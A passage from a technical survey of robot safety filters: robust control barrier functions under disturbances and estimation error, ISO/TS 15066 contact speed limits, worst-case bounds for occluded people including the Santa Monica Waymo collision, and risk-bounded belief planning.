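If the cart may also carry a hidden load of 5 kg, the guaranteed deceleration falls to $(50-20)/15=2$ m/s² and the stopping distance grows to 0.25 m. The filter has to check both masses because the action determines which is worse. The loaded cart is harder to stop under heavy braking, but the empty cart speeds up faster when the push exceeds the braking force.

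Brake delay can increase the stopping distance just as much. If the brakes take 0.05 seconds to respond, a 20 N push accelerates the empty cart to 1.1 m/s in the meantime, and the total distance is again about 0.25 m. A proof that treats the brakes as instantaneous does not account for this delay.

Finding $h$ is harder for an arm with many joints. Freire and colleagues start from a controller that can hold the robot at a chosen resting position and calculate how much room this takes under the worst disturbance. They tested two versions on a simulated mass that had to stay within 0.8 metres of the centre while its nominal controller tried to reach 1 metre. The brakes and motor could supply accelerations of up to 20 m/s², and the disturbance up to 2 m/s².

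An ordinary filter without the disturbance term reached states where no action met its condition. It kept running only because the team let it relax the condition at a penalty, and it then slightly exceeded the limits. Both robust filters stayed within every limit without this relaxation. One approached the boundary more slowly than the ordinary filter, while the other approached about as fast but stopped further away.

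Input-to-state safety instead accepts a small violation whose size depends on the disturbance, as the model-error margin for lossy encoders does. For the cart, this requires spare braking force, because the filter would have to command more than 50 N as soon as $h$ became negative. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a barrier that needs no explicit disturbance bound and creates a buffer zone near the boundary. However, 50 N brakes can't stop a cart against a steady push of 60 N, whichever barrier is used, so the designer still needs a reason to believe that such a push won't occur.

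Estimating the disturbance can make a controller less conservative. Daş and Murray (2022), in *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, estimate the unknown input from how $h$ changes and allow only for the remaining error. If a cart's mass is known, its controller can calculate the push from the measured deceleration. If the mass is also unknown, the controller needs a second reading at a different braking force to determine both. As long as the push stays the same between readings, adding 10 N of braking increases the deceleration by 1 m/s² for the empty cart and by 0.67 m/s² for the loaded one.

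### Errors in the estimated state

The filter also needs the gap and the speed, which it usually has to estimate. If the gap estimate can be off by 3 cm and the speed estimate by 0.1 m/s, a cart with an estimated speed of 1 m/s could be moving at 1.1 m/s. To allow for the 20 N push as well, the cart needs an estimated gap of $0.03+1.1^2/6=0.23$ m.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build this allowance into the condition. If the estimate $\hat x$ differs from the true state by at most $\varepsilon$, the action must satisfy

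$$\nabla h(\hat x)\cdot\bigl(f(\hat x)+g(\hat x)u\bigr)-\varepsilon\bigl(L_1+L_2\lVert u\rVert\bigr)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(\hat x).$$

The constant $L_1$ bounds how quickly the terms without the action can change with the state, and $L_2$ bounds how quickly the term that multiplies the action can change. A stronger action requires more margin because an error in the state also makes the action's effect uncertain.

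The proof assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely, although the robot knows the inverse relationship only approximately. The opaque bottle violates this assumption. An engineer could widen $\varepsilon$ to cover both full and empty bottles, but could not tell from the small errors measured on visible quantities that this is necessary.

Observer-based methods relax this assumption by combining measurements over time, for instance to calculate speed from successive positions. Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, give two versions. If the estimation error stays below a known bound $M(t)$, the filter can require

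$$h(\hat x)\ \ge\ L_h\,M(t),$$

where $L_h$ is the steepest slope of $h$. Alternatively, the observer supplies a set that contains the true state, and the filter looks for one action that is safe for every state in the set. Both versions require known limits on the disturbance, the sensor noise and the initial error.

Agrawal and Panagou tested the second version on a small quadrotor drone that had to fly a figure of eight without hitting a barrier placed across its path. The drone slowed down but still crashed into the barrier when it used an ordinary filter that treated the state estimate as exact, whereas it stayed clear with the new filter. The experiment does not establish a strict worst-case bound, because they took the estimator's 99.8 percent confidence region as the set of possible states. They also estimated the disturbances from hovering flight, which may not include the air forces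 that act on a drone in fast turns.

The limits can also depend on each other in a circle. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that error bounds for observers usually assume that the state remains in a known region, which is close to what the barrier is supposed to prove. Its controller keeps the state in a larger region whatever the error bound, so the designer can calculate the bound there and use it to protect the smaller safe region. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses limited actuators by shrinking the set of acceptable estimates until every remaining estimate has a safe action and implies that the true state is safe.

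The robot doesn't always need the full state. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, study linear systems in which the barrier condition depends on the state only through a single number $z$. If the filter overestimates $z$ by at most $\rho(t)$, it can require

$$\hat z+D\,u+b\ \ge\ \rho(t),$$

where $D$ and $b$ are known. An underestimate only makes the filter more cautious, so the proof needs no limit on it. The error can vanish over time if every unobservable motion that affects the safety constraint dies away.

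In the aircraft simulation, the sensors missed one direction of motion. The aircraft's sideslip angle peaked at about 1.45 degrees without a filter, and two filters kept it within 0.25 degrees. In one design, the estimate could not converge faster than the hidden motion died away. The other used rates in the barrier condition that made the hidden motion cancel out, so the current measurements determined $z$ directly. This assumes an exact linear model with no unknown push and a bound on the initial error. The approach doesn't remove the cart's hidden load, because a constant mass does not die away.

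### Calibrating the error from recorded runs

Where no theoretical error bound exists, trials can supply one. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, published a method in August that combines a barrier with a reachability value, the smallest safety margin the system will meet if it acts as safely as it can. The calibration has four steps:

1. Run the robot $M$ times with its usual controller and filter, and use laboratory equipment to record the true state beside the estimate.
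2. For each run, find the largest estimation error at any sampling time.
3. Sort these errors and take the one at position $(M+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up, where $\delta$ is the tolerated risk.
4. Add an allowance for error growth between samples, shrink the safe region by the result, and compute the barrier for the estimated state.

With 500 runs and a tolerated risk of 5 percent, the third step selects the 476th smallest error. Under the method's assumptions, a new run stays safe throughout with probability at least 95 percent. In a simulated task with noisy position readings and circular obstacles, the calibrated error was 0.0742 over 5-second runs, and the observed safety rate exceeded 95 percent.

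The method requires known dynamics, bounded disturbances, valid limits on error growth, and new runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs. The errors determine the filter, which in turn affects the errors, so Jahanshahi and Chen recommend repeating the calibration until the result settles. The barrier requires a calculation over a grid of states, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows.

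The example also shows why a statistical error bound does not cover every disturbance in the assumed set. The simulated disturbances were random, so they largely cancelled over time. The estimator never uses the position readings to correct its speed estimate, so a steady disturbance of 0.1 m/s², which is within the assumed limits, would cause a speed error of 0.5 m/s after 5 seconds, almost seven times the calibrated bound. A gently sloping floor could have this effect on a real cart if all the calibration runs were on level ground.

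The example's allowance for error growth between samples is also too small. It is based on a maximum growth rate of 0.0146 per second, but the disturbance alone can change the speed error by 0.1 per second in each direction. Correcting this adds only about 0.01 to the bound because the samples are 0.02 seconds apart, but the correction would be larger with less frequent samples.

### Why contact needs separate treatment

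When two rigid bodies collide, their velocities jump instantly. At that moment the state does not follow a smooth equation of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, so the proof behind the barrier condition does not apply. Contact is also hard to predict because a tiny difference in an object's position can determine whether the robot touches it.

Real bodies deform slightly, so the contact force rises steeply but not instantly. If a body part acts as a spring with constant $k$, a robot that hits it at speed $v$ initially increases the force at the rate $kv$. For a hand with a spring constant of 75 N/mm and a robot moving at 1 m/s, this rate is 75 N per millisecond. A barrier based on measured force, $h=F_{\max}-F$, would stay at $F_{\max}$ until contact and then leave the robot only a few milliseconds to react.

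A speed limit avoids the need to predict contact. The designer calculates the fastest speed at which an impact would be tolerable and keeps the robot at or below that speed wherever contact is possible. The barrier then limits the robot's speed or kinetic energy, which its motors can reduce before any contact occurs.

The robot can also keep pressing after the impact, so the controller needs a limit on sustained force. Many arms can behave like a spring that pulls the gripper towards a target position. If this spring has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and the target is never more than 5 cm beyond the gripper, the steady force is at most 50 N, whatever object is in the way. Lower stiffness reduces the force but makes the arm less precise.

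### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, calculates speed limits this way. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the three numbers the specification gives for each body region: a maximum force, an effective spring constant and an effective mass.

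*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains the derivation. A spring compressed until it exerts the force $F_{\max}$ stores the energy $F_{\max}^2/(2k)$. The specification assumes that the body part absorbs all the kinetic energy of the relative motion, $\tfrac12\mu v^2$. Setting the two equal gives

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \mu=\Bigl(\frac1{m_H}+\frac1{m_R}\Bigr)^{-1},\qquad m_R=\frac M2+m_L .$$

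Here $m_H$ is the mass of the body part, $M$ the mass of the robot's moving parts and $m_L$ the mass of its payload. The reduced mass $\mu$ is small if the body part is light and can move away.

Take an arm with 16 kg of moving parts that holds a 1 kg bottle, so $m_R=9$ kg. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits of 280 N during the first half second of contact and 140 N after that. If the hand can move freely, its effective mass of 0.6 kg gives $\mu=0.56$ kg, and the permissible speed is

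$$v_{\max}=\frac{280}{\sqrt{0.5625\times75{,}000}}\approx1.36\ \text{m/s}.$$

The same arm has very different limits if it hits something else. The table uses the specification's values for each body region and treats a clamped hand as unable to move.

| What the arm hits | Force limit | Spring constant | Effective mass | Permissible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s |
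| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.65 m/s |
| Hand, clamped against a table | 140 N | 75 N/mm | Cannot move | 0.17 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s |

If a designer allows 1.36 m/s because only hands should be near the bottle, and the arm hits a face that the camera did not see, the formula gives about 640 N, ten times the limit for the face. A hidden payload matters less here than it did for the cart. Another 2 kg in the bottle barely changes the speed limit for a free hand but lowers the limit for a clamped hand by about a tenth.

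Published calculations can be more cautious about free contact. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculated speeds of 0.13 and 0.16 m/s for two commercial arms where they might clamp a hand, and 0.26 and 0.32 m/s without clamping. The speeds without clamping are exactly twice those with it, so the calculation doubled the force limit but evidently did not allow for the hand moving away.

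The formula simplifies each body region to a single spring. Half the moving mass is also only a rough value for $m_R$, because an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of impact. The specification limits pressure as well, so the shape of the contact matters. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that when pressure is the limiting factor, halving the contact area halves the permissible speed. If a bottle breaks during a task, a speed limit calculated for its smooth side may therefore no longer be valid. The review also describes newer studies that measure pain thresholds for individual body regions and could replace the specification's conservative tables.

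The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporates the former content of ISO/TS 15066, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, says this content is in Part 2 and lists three ways for people and robots to work together, which are guiding the robot by hand, monitoring speed and separation, and limiting power and force. ISO's product page (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to Part 2. The scope of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots, household products and service robots in places open to the public. It therefore doesn't cover an arm that pours drinks in a home, although the same physics applies.

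### When the bound is wrong or too wide

All these methods depend on limits that the designer must supply. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treats the disturbance set as part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the robot is supposed to work. The proof does not guarantee safety outside those conditions, and a disturbance even slightly beyond the set can cause a noticeable collision.

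Suppose the cart's designer allows for a 20 N push, so the cart begins full braking from 1 m/s at a gap of 0.17 m. If the push is actually $W$ newtons, with $W$ greater than 20, the cart reaches the shelf at

$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{\frac{W-20}{30}}\ \text{m/s}.$$

A 21 N push leaves the cart less than a centimetre short of the distance it needs to stop, but it still hits at 0.18 m/s. At 30 N, the impact speed is 0.58 m/s, and at 50 N the cart doesn't slow down at all. An extra centimetre of clearance therefore protects against a push slightly above the assumed bound, but not against one far above it.

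A wider bound covers more cases, but the cost rises steeply as the assumed push approaches the braking force:

| Assumed limit on the push | Gap needed to stop from 1 m/s | Highest safe speed at a gap of 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 0.10 m | 2.24 m/s |
| 20 N | 0.17 m | 1.73 m/s |
| 30 N | 0.25 m | 1.41 m/s |
| 40 N | 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 49 N | 5.00 m | 0.32 m/s |
| 50 N | No gap is enough | 0 m/s |

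A single bound can cover causes the designer never identified, provided that they act through the same equation and their combined effect stays within it. Under full braking, the hidden 5 kg load and the 20 N push together have the same effect as a 30 N push on the empty cart. If a wet floor reduces the available braking force to 30 N, the 20 N push has the same effect as a 40 N push on a dry floor. Engineers can test a bound by braking hard at a safe distance. If an empty cart slows by less than 3 m/s² under full braking, the 20 N bound is wrong. A test on a dry floor doesn't show whether the bound holds on a wet one.

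Even with a sensible bound, a filter can reduce a policy's success rate if its corrections disrupt the task. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), a learned policy sorted blocks beside a person's moving hand. The policy succeeded in 43 percent of trials with a barrier-function filter that pushed the arm away from the hand, and in 80 percent with a filter that only slowed or stopped the arm along its planned path. The barrier-function filter often moved the arm into positions missing from the policy's training data, and the policy struggled to recover.

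For tasks with contact, the same team limited the robot's kinetic energy to 0.265 joules near a free hand, 0.014 joules near a clamped hand and 0.001 joules near an eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 9 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.24, 0.06 and 0.015 m/s. A designer who cannot rule out contact with an eye would have to slow the arm to 0.015 m/s, even if almost every contact is with a hand.

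Some hidden quantities do not act as forces. The rice in an opaque bottle hardly changes how the arm moves, so a bound on unknown joint forces does not prevent spills. A person behind a shelf exerts no force on an approaching cart but leaves it less room to stop.

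## Worst-case bounds for people and objects out of sight

A cart can pass a shelf safely without seeing behind it if its speed leaves time to stop for someone who steps out. Engineers usually establish such a bound in four steps:

1. Mark all the space that the sensors cannot see.
2. Assume that a person or a moving object could be anywhere in it.
3. For each moment of the next few seconds, enlarge this region by the distance that the person could have covered at an assumed top speed.
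4. Allow an action only if the robot can follow it with a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that stays clear of the enlarged region.

The proof depends on the assumed top speed, on sensors that detect everyone in the space they cover, and on brakes that work as modelled.

### Keeping track of where someone could be

Let $H_k$ be the set of places where an undetected person could be at observation $k$, $S_k$ the positions of the people the robot can see, and $V_k$ the space in which its sensors would detect a person. At the start, $H_0$ is everything outside $V_0$. If people move at up to $w$ metres per second and the next observation comes $\Delta$ seconds later, the set becomes

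$$H_{k+1}=\bigl[(H_k\cup S_k)\oplus B(w\Delta)\bigr]\setminus V_{k+1}.$$

The operation $\oplus\,B(w\Delta)$ adds every point within $w\Delta$, so the square brackets contain every place a person could have reached. The software then removes $V_{k+1}$, because the sensors would have detected anyone there. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) uses a more general form for road traffic that also limits each vehicle's acceleration.

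Suppose a cart's sensors show that a side aisle is empty. The only other entrance to the aisle is 5 m from the cart's path. As the cart moves on, a stack of pallets 1 m from its path blocks the view. If people move at up to 2 m/s, someone who was waiting just outside the far entrance can be no closer to the path than 3 m after one second and 1 m after two. The minimum distance then stays at 1 m, because the sensors still cover the space in front of the pallets. Software that used only the latest view would have to allow for a person right behind the pallets as soon as they blocked the view.

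Memory also keeps each new set within the enlarged old one, so a braking manoeuvre that was safe against the old set remains safe against the new one. Without memory, a new obstruction can suddenly make a large region count as occupied, and the manoeuvre may then fail the check.

The visible space $V$ must contain only places where the robot would detect a person. A camera may cover a dark corner and still miss someone crouching in it. Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the assumed field of view by a margin to allow for imperfect perception. The space beneath and directly in front of a vehicle often lies outside $V$ too, as it did for the lidar in the Cruise crash.

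### A speed limit for passing a shelf

Now a person may be standing out of sight, 1 m from the cart's path, and can step out at 2 m/s. The person needs 0.5 seconds to reach the path. The cart reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s², the deceleration that the cart in the previous section could guarantee against a 20 N push. To be at rest before the person arrives, its speed $v$ must satisfy

$$0.3+\frac v3\ \le\ 0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\ \le\ 0.6\ \text{m/s}.$$

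At this speed, the cart stops within 0.24 m. At 1.5 m/s, it would still be moving at 0.9 m/s when the person reached its path. For a distance $d$, a reaction time $t_r$ and a braking rate $b$, the general limit is

$$v\ \le\ b\Bigl(\frac dw-t_r\Bigr).$$

| Change to the example | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 m/s |
| Path runs 0.5 m further from the shelf | 1.35 m/s |
| Brakes are twice as strong | 1.2 m/s |
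| Reaction takes half as long | 1.05 m/s |
| A hidden 5 kg load reduces braking to 2 m/s² | 0.4 m/s |
| Person can run out at 3 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| Path runs 0.4 m closer to the shelf | 0 m/s |

One second after the cart lost sight of the side aisle, the 3 m distance there allows the cart to travel at up to 3.6 m/s. Software without memory would limit it to 0.6 m/s.

The limit applies only beside places where someone could emerge. The cart may approach such a place faster as long as it can stop before reaching it. At 1 m away, it can travel at 1.7 m/s.

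The pouring arm is a harder case because its bottle blocks the wrist camera's view at close range. A hand 10 cm behind the bottle and moving at 2 m/s can reach it in 0.05 seconds, before the arm has begun to react. The arm needs a second camera, or it must move slowly enough that contact does no harm.

The robot's stopped state also has to be acceptable. Someone can still walk into a stationary cart in a warehouse, but this rarely matters. A car that stops in a junction can be hit by crossing traffic, so its fallback has to end before or beyond the junction.

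### Reachable sets in traffic and on small robots

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, applied the construction to hidden vehicles. Their software compares the sensors' field of view with a road map and places an imaginary vehicle at each edge from which real traffic could emerge. The imaginary vehicle can have any speed from zero to 110 percent of the speed limit, and the software computes all the places it could reach.

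Every 0.1 seconds, the planner proposes a short movement followed by a braking manoeuvre and checks both against these reachable sets. If it finds no movement that passes, the car carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the previous check. The car therefore always has a safe manoeuvre available, provided it starts with one.

In one simulation, a container hid one arm of a T-junction until the car was about 2 m from the lane it was going to join. Without the imaginary vehicles, the car kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, detected a real vehicle and could not stop in time. With the imaginary vehicles, it stopped and gave way. When no real vehicle was coming, the car slowed to about 2.4 m/s, got a clear view and merged.

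The guarantee covers only traffic that follows certain rules. Orzechowski and colleagues leave out hidden vehicles that don't have right of way, so the guarantee doesn't cover a hidden driver who ignores a stop sign. They also assume perfect perception of everything in view.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, turned the same idea into a safety filter that works with any nominal policy. The filter simulates a fallback manoeuvre and measures its distance from the enlarged hidden regions at each future moment. Like the control barrier functions described above, it then limits the current action so that none of these distances can fall below zero. One update takes 1.6 to 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 69 to 187 milliseconds in the same tests for OA-MPC, a 2025 method that plans whole trajectories around hidden obstacles.

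The team simulated robots among moving obstacles that blocked their view. In the most crowded scenes, a robot with limited steering completed its route in 86 percent of runs, and one with limited acceleration did so in 70 percent. No other method that strictly enforced all its constraints did better. In the remaining runs, the robot collided or the filter found no permitted action.

These failures are possible despite the proof because the simulations did not always meet its conditions. The robot's state has to pass a new check after each observation, and it can fail that check when a moving obstacle hides new space. The fallback must also end in a region where the robot can stay clear of the growing sets. The simulations used a fixed clearance for this region that ignores the robot's speed. A robot standing still at the region's edge loses that clearance before it can accelerate away, because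 the imaginary obstacle approaches at 1 m/s.

The team also tested two small wheeled robots at a crossing where a wall blocked their view of each other. With an ordinary filter, the first robot reacted only when the second came into view, and they collided. With the new filter, the first robot steered away from the hidden area before it detected anything and reached its goal.

### The Santa Monica collision

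On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video from the car and a school camera.

Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15-mph zone. It braked, but the front right of the car hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March.

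The US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given these conditions.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. These are the company's measurements, and the NTSB's account neither confirms nor disputes them. Waymo also states that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This estimate comes from a model that Waymo describes as peer-reviewed, but the post gives neither the assumed reaction time nor the braking rate. In *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), Waymo wrote that there was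 no universally accepted way to evaluate the safety of automated driving.

The comparison may well be right about reactions. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, the human only has to start braking about a quarter of a second later to hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 mph. But it leaves out the choice of speed before the girl appeared. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that a model that starts when the child becomes visible ignores how a careful driver would already have adjusted to the obvious risk of children at drop-off time.

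Waymo's own figures show how much the starting speed mattered. With constant braking, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could have stopped completely within the same distance from

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx15.9\ \text{mph}.$$

A rough calculation that ignores the girl's own movement suggests the car would have stopped just short of where it hit her if it had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, and had begun to brake at the same point. This doesn't show that the car broke any rule, but it does show that a good reaction after detection is weak evidence that the speed before detection was appropriate.

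Meeting a strict worst-case bound would have required slowing down by far more than 2 mph. Suppose the car passes 1 m from the queue, a child can run out at 3 m/s, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay. The formula for the cart then gives a maximum speed of about 1.1 m/s (2.4 mph), which is below walking pace and slower than almost anyone drives past a queue of cars.

### When the worst case stops the robot

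The main objection to worst-case bounds is that a cautious robot may never find a safe moment to move if someone could be behind every obstacle and the region that person could reach keeps growing. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) reproduced this effect in a driving simulator. A car that had to avoid the entire reachable set of hidden traffic froze before a T-junction partly blocked by parked trucks.

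A local speed limit is often sufficient for a slow robot. A cart that normally travels at 1.5 m/s needs 67 seconds for a 100 m trip. If 20 m of the route lie beside blind corners and the cart covers that stretch at 0.6 m/s, the trip takes 20 seconds longer, not counting braking and acceleration. A warehouse operator can reduce the delay by painting the cart's lane farther from the shelves.

Limiting what the hidden person may do makes the bound less cautious, but the bound then holds only if the person stays within those limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules that define when a car has behaved properly. They accept that "I couldn't see him" is often a poor excuse, but they reject the assumption that every hidden place contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible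 speed, because it leads to unnaturally defensive driving. Their rules instead assume that hidden road users move at reasonable speeds.

What counts as reasonable depends on the road. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must allow for them. Where cars have priority, a driver may assume that a person on the pavement will not suddenly run into the road. If a child does so anyway and the car cannot stop, the child is hurt even though the car followed the rules. In that case, the bound limits the car's share of the blame, not the risk of injury. To limit injuries, an engineer has to check how people behave at the site, for example by measuring how fast they come round the corners.

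A better viewpoint can let the robot move faster without weakening the guarantee. The frozen car in Zhang and Fisac's simulation had to find a single trajectory that would be safe whatever a hidden vehicle did over several seconds. A real car would see the vehicle at some point and could respond. Zhang and Fisac therefore describe the problem as a two-stage game. In the first stage, a pursuer tries to get close without being seen. In the second, the pursuer and the robot can see each other.

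Solving the second stage gives a danger zone $D(x)$, which contains every position of the other vehicle from which a car in state $x$ could no longer avoid a collision, even with a clear view. The car is safe if it can follow a trajectory on which

$$H_t\cap D(x_t)=\emptyset\quad\text{at all times }t.$$

This means that nobody can enter the danger zone unseen. Movements that reveal more space shrink $H$, so a planner that looks several steps ahead favours them when they allow faster progress later.

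At the same T-junction, the car with this planner slowed down and kept moving. In one run, a vehicle appeared late but outside the danger zone, and the car accelerated through ahead of it. In another run, the vehicle appeared earlier and would have entered the danger zone, so the car stopped, let it pass and then drove on. To overtake a truck on a two-way road, the car first dropped back to see past it. A cart can similarly swing wide before a corner to see more of what is around it.

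The exact game takes too long to solve while driving, so Zhang and Fisac used simplified vehicle dynamics and approximated the danger zone. They applied the game to only one hidden vehicle at a time and avoided the whole reachable set of any other hidden vehicle. Their simulator supplied the exact state of every visible vehicle.

Likelihoods can also help without weakening the guarantee. Nyberg and colleagues choose the plan that works best if nobody appears, but consider only plans that leave a safe fallback if somebody does. They tested this on a simulated crest that reduced the car's view from 50 to 15 m. With 5 m/s² of braking and a 0.2-second delay, a car can stop within 15 m from at most about 11 m/s, which is below this car's target speed of 15 m/s.

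A planner that ignored hidden vehicles hit a stationary car behind the crest. Adding a safety filter prevented the collision, but the filter did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a vehicle was there. On an empty road, the car then sped up until the filter stopped it again. The new planner slowed down in advance, so the filter never intervened. The first two planners had the same preferences, so the abrupt braking happened because the planner did not account for the filter.

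Some designers go further and replace the worst-case bound with a probabilistic one, which allows a small probability that the car will encounter someone it cannot avoid hitting.

### Why imagined empty space is not evidence

When a rollout moves the camera past a shelf, a video world model has to fill in what is behind the shelf. What it fills in reflects its training recordings, so a single predicted future will usually show an empty floor.

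A safety check can miss a hidden person even if it samples many futures from the world model. Suppose someone stands behind one shelf in a thousand and the model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the check draws 100 independent rollouts, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them will include a person. The chance is the same when someone is actually behind the shelf, because the model starts from the same camera image. Even a rollout that includes a person covers only one position and one walking speed, whereas a worst-case bound has to cover every position and speed the person could have.

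Some learned systems remember people who have gone out of view. In one example from *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026), the learned driving planner SparseDrive stopped tracking a road user once another vehicle hid it, then planned a path through the place where it was heading. BeyondSight kept an estimate of the hidden road user and left more clearance. This is an improvement, but the estimate predicts where the road user probably is and does not cover everywhere it could be. It also depends on an earlier sighting, so it would not have helped in Santa Monica if, as Waymo says, its car first detected the girl as she emerged.

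A robot with a video world model can still have a worst-case bound if separate software maintains the set $H$ from depth measurements and a map. The world model can propose actions, and a filter like *OcclusionCBF*'s can check them. The planner can also use imagined images to guess which viewpoint will reveal the most. But the software must keep each region in $H$ until a real sensor has covered it, and must repeat the safety check with the real observation before each step.

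## Planning with probabilities over the hidden state

A worst-case bound makes the pouring arm treat every opaque bottle as full. If the arm can weigh a bottle, it can instead keep a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden state, and tilt the bottle once the risk is low enough. The arm then pours more often, but its safety depends on having accurate probabilities as well as a complete list of possible states.

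### Updating the belief

After taking an action $a$ and receiving an observation $o$, the robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule. In the notation of the POMDP, Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, use the update

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(s'',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s'')\,b(s)} .$$

The sum in the numerator predicts the next state from the old belief. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

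Weighing a closed bottle doesn't change its contents, so only the reweighting matters. Suppose half the bottles are full, and the force sensor reads "light" with probability 0.05 for a full bottle and 0.9 for an empty one. After one light reading,

$$b(\text{full})=\frac{0.05\times0.5}{0.05\times0.5+0.9\times0.5}\approx0.053 .$$

Each light reading divides the odds of a full bottle by 18. A second independent light reading therefore lowers the odds from 1:18 to 1:324, which leaves a 0.3 percent chance that the bottle is full.

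The second reading only helps this much if the two readings' errors are independent. Suppose the sensor sticks during 4 percent of lifts and then reads "light" whatever the arm is holding, while the overall error rates stay the same. Two light readings from one lift now leave a 4.7 percent chance that the bottle is full. Ten light readings in a row raise that chance to 10 percent, because such a long run makes a stuck sensor more likely. Even with an empty bottle, a working sensor would probably have read "heavy" at least once by then. Software that assumed independence would calculate a chance of less than one in a trillion from the same ten readings.

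The starting belief, or prior, matters just as much:

| Share of full bottles | Chance of full after one light reading | After two independent light readings | After two light readings from a sensor that can stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 33% | 2.7% | 31% |
| 99% | 85% | 23% | 83% |

If people mostly hand the robot bottles with something in them, a 50 percent prior on empty makes the arm far too confident that it is holding an empty one. More readings can correct a poor prior if their errors are independent, but a possibility the designer left out has a prior of zero, which no reading can raise.

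### Risk at each moment and over the whole task

A limit of 1 percent on each step permits far more than 1 percent over a task. If 100 steps each fail independently with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63 .$$

The total risk depends on whether the spills are independent. If an arm tilts 100 different bottles, each with an independent 1 percent chance of spilling, the chance of at least one spill is about 63 percent. Suppose instead that the arm tilts one bottle 100 times. The bottle has a 1 percent chance of being full, and it spills on the first tilt if it is full and never otherwise. The risk at each tilt is at most 1 percent, and so is the total risk, because the same hidden fact decides every outcome.

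An engineer who doesn't know how the failures depend on each other can add up the separate risks. The sum is never smaller than the total risk, a rule known as Boole's inequality. To limit the total to 1 percent over 100 steps, the engineer can allow each step a risk of 0.01 percent. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes earlier planners that used this rule to split one joint limit into separate ones. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) limits the total collision probability but lets the planner distribute it unevenly, so a cart could use most of its allowance at one narrow passage and almost none in an open hall.

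A limit on expected cost doesn't generally limit the probability of failure. An average spill of 1 gram per pour could mean 1 gram every time or 100 grams in one pour out of a hundred.

### Planning under a chance constraint

A chance-constrained POMDP asks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those whose total failure probability stays below a limit $\Delta$. Starting from the belief $b_0$, the constraint is

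$$P_\pi\bigl[(s_t,a_t)\in\mathcal{F}\ \text{for some } t\ge0\ \big|\ b_0\bigr]\ \le\ \Delta ,$$

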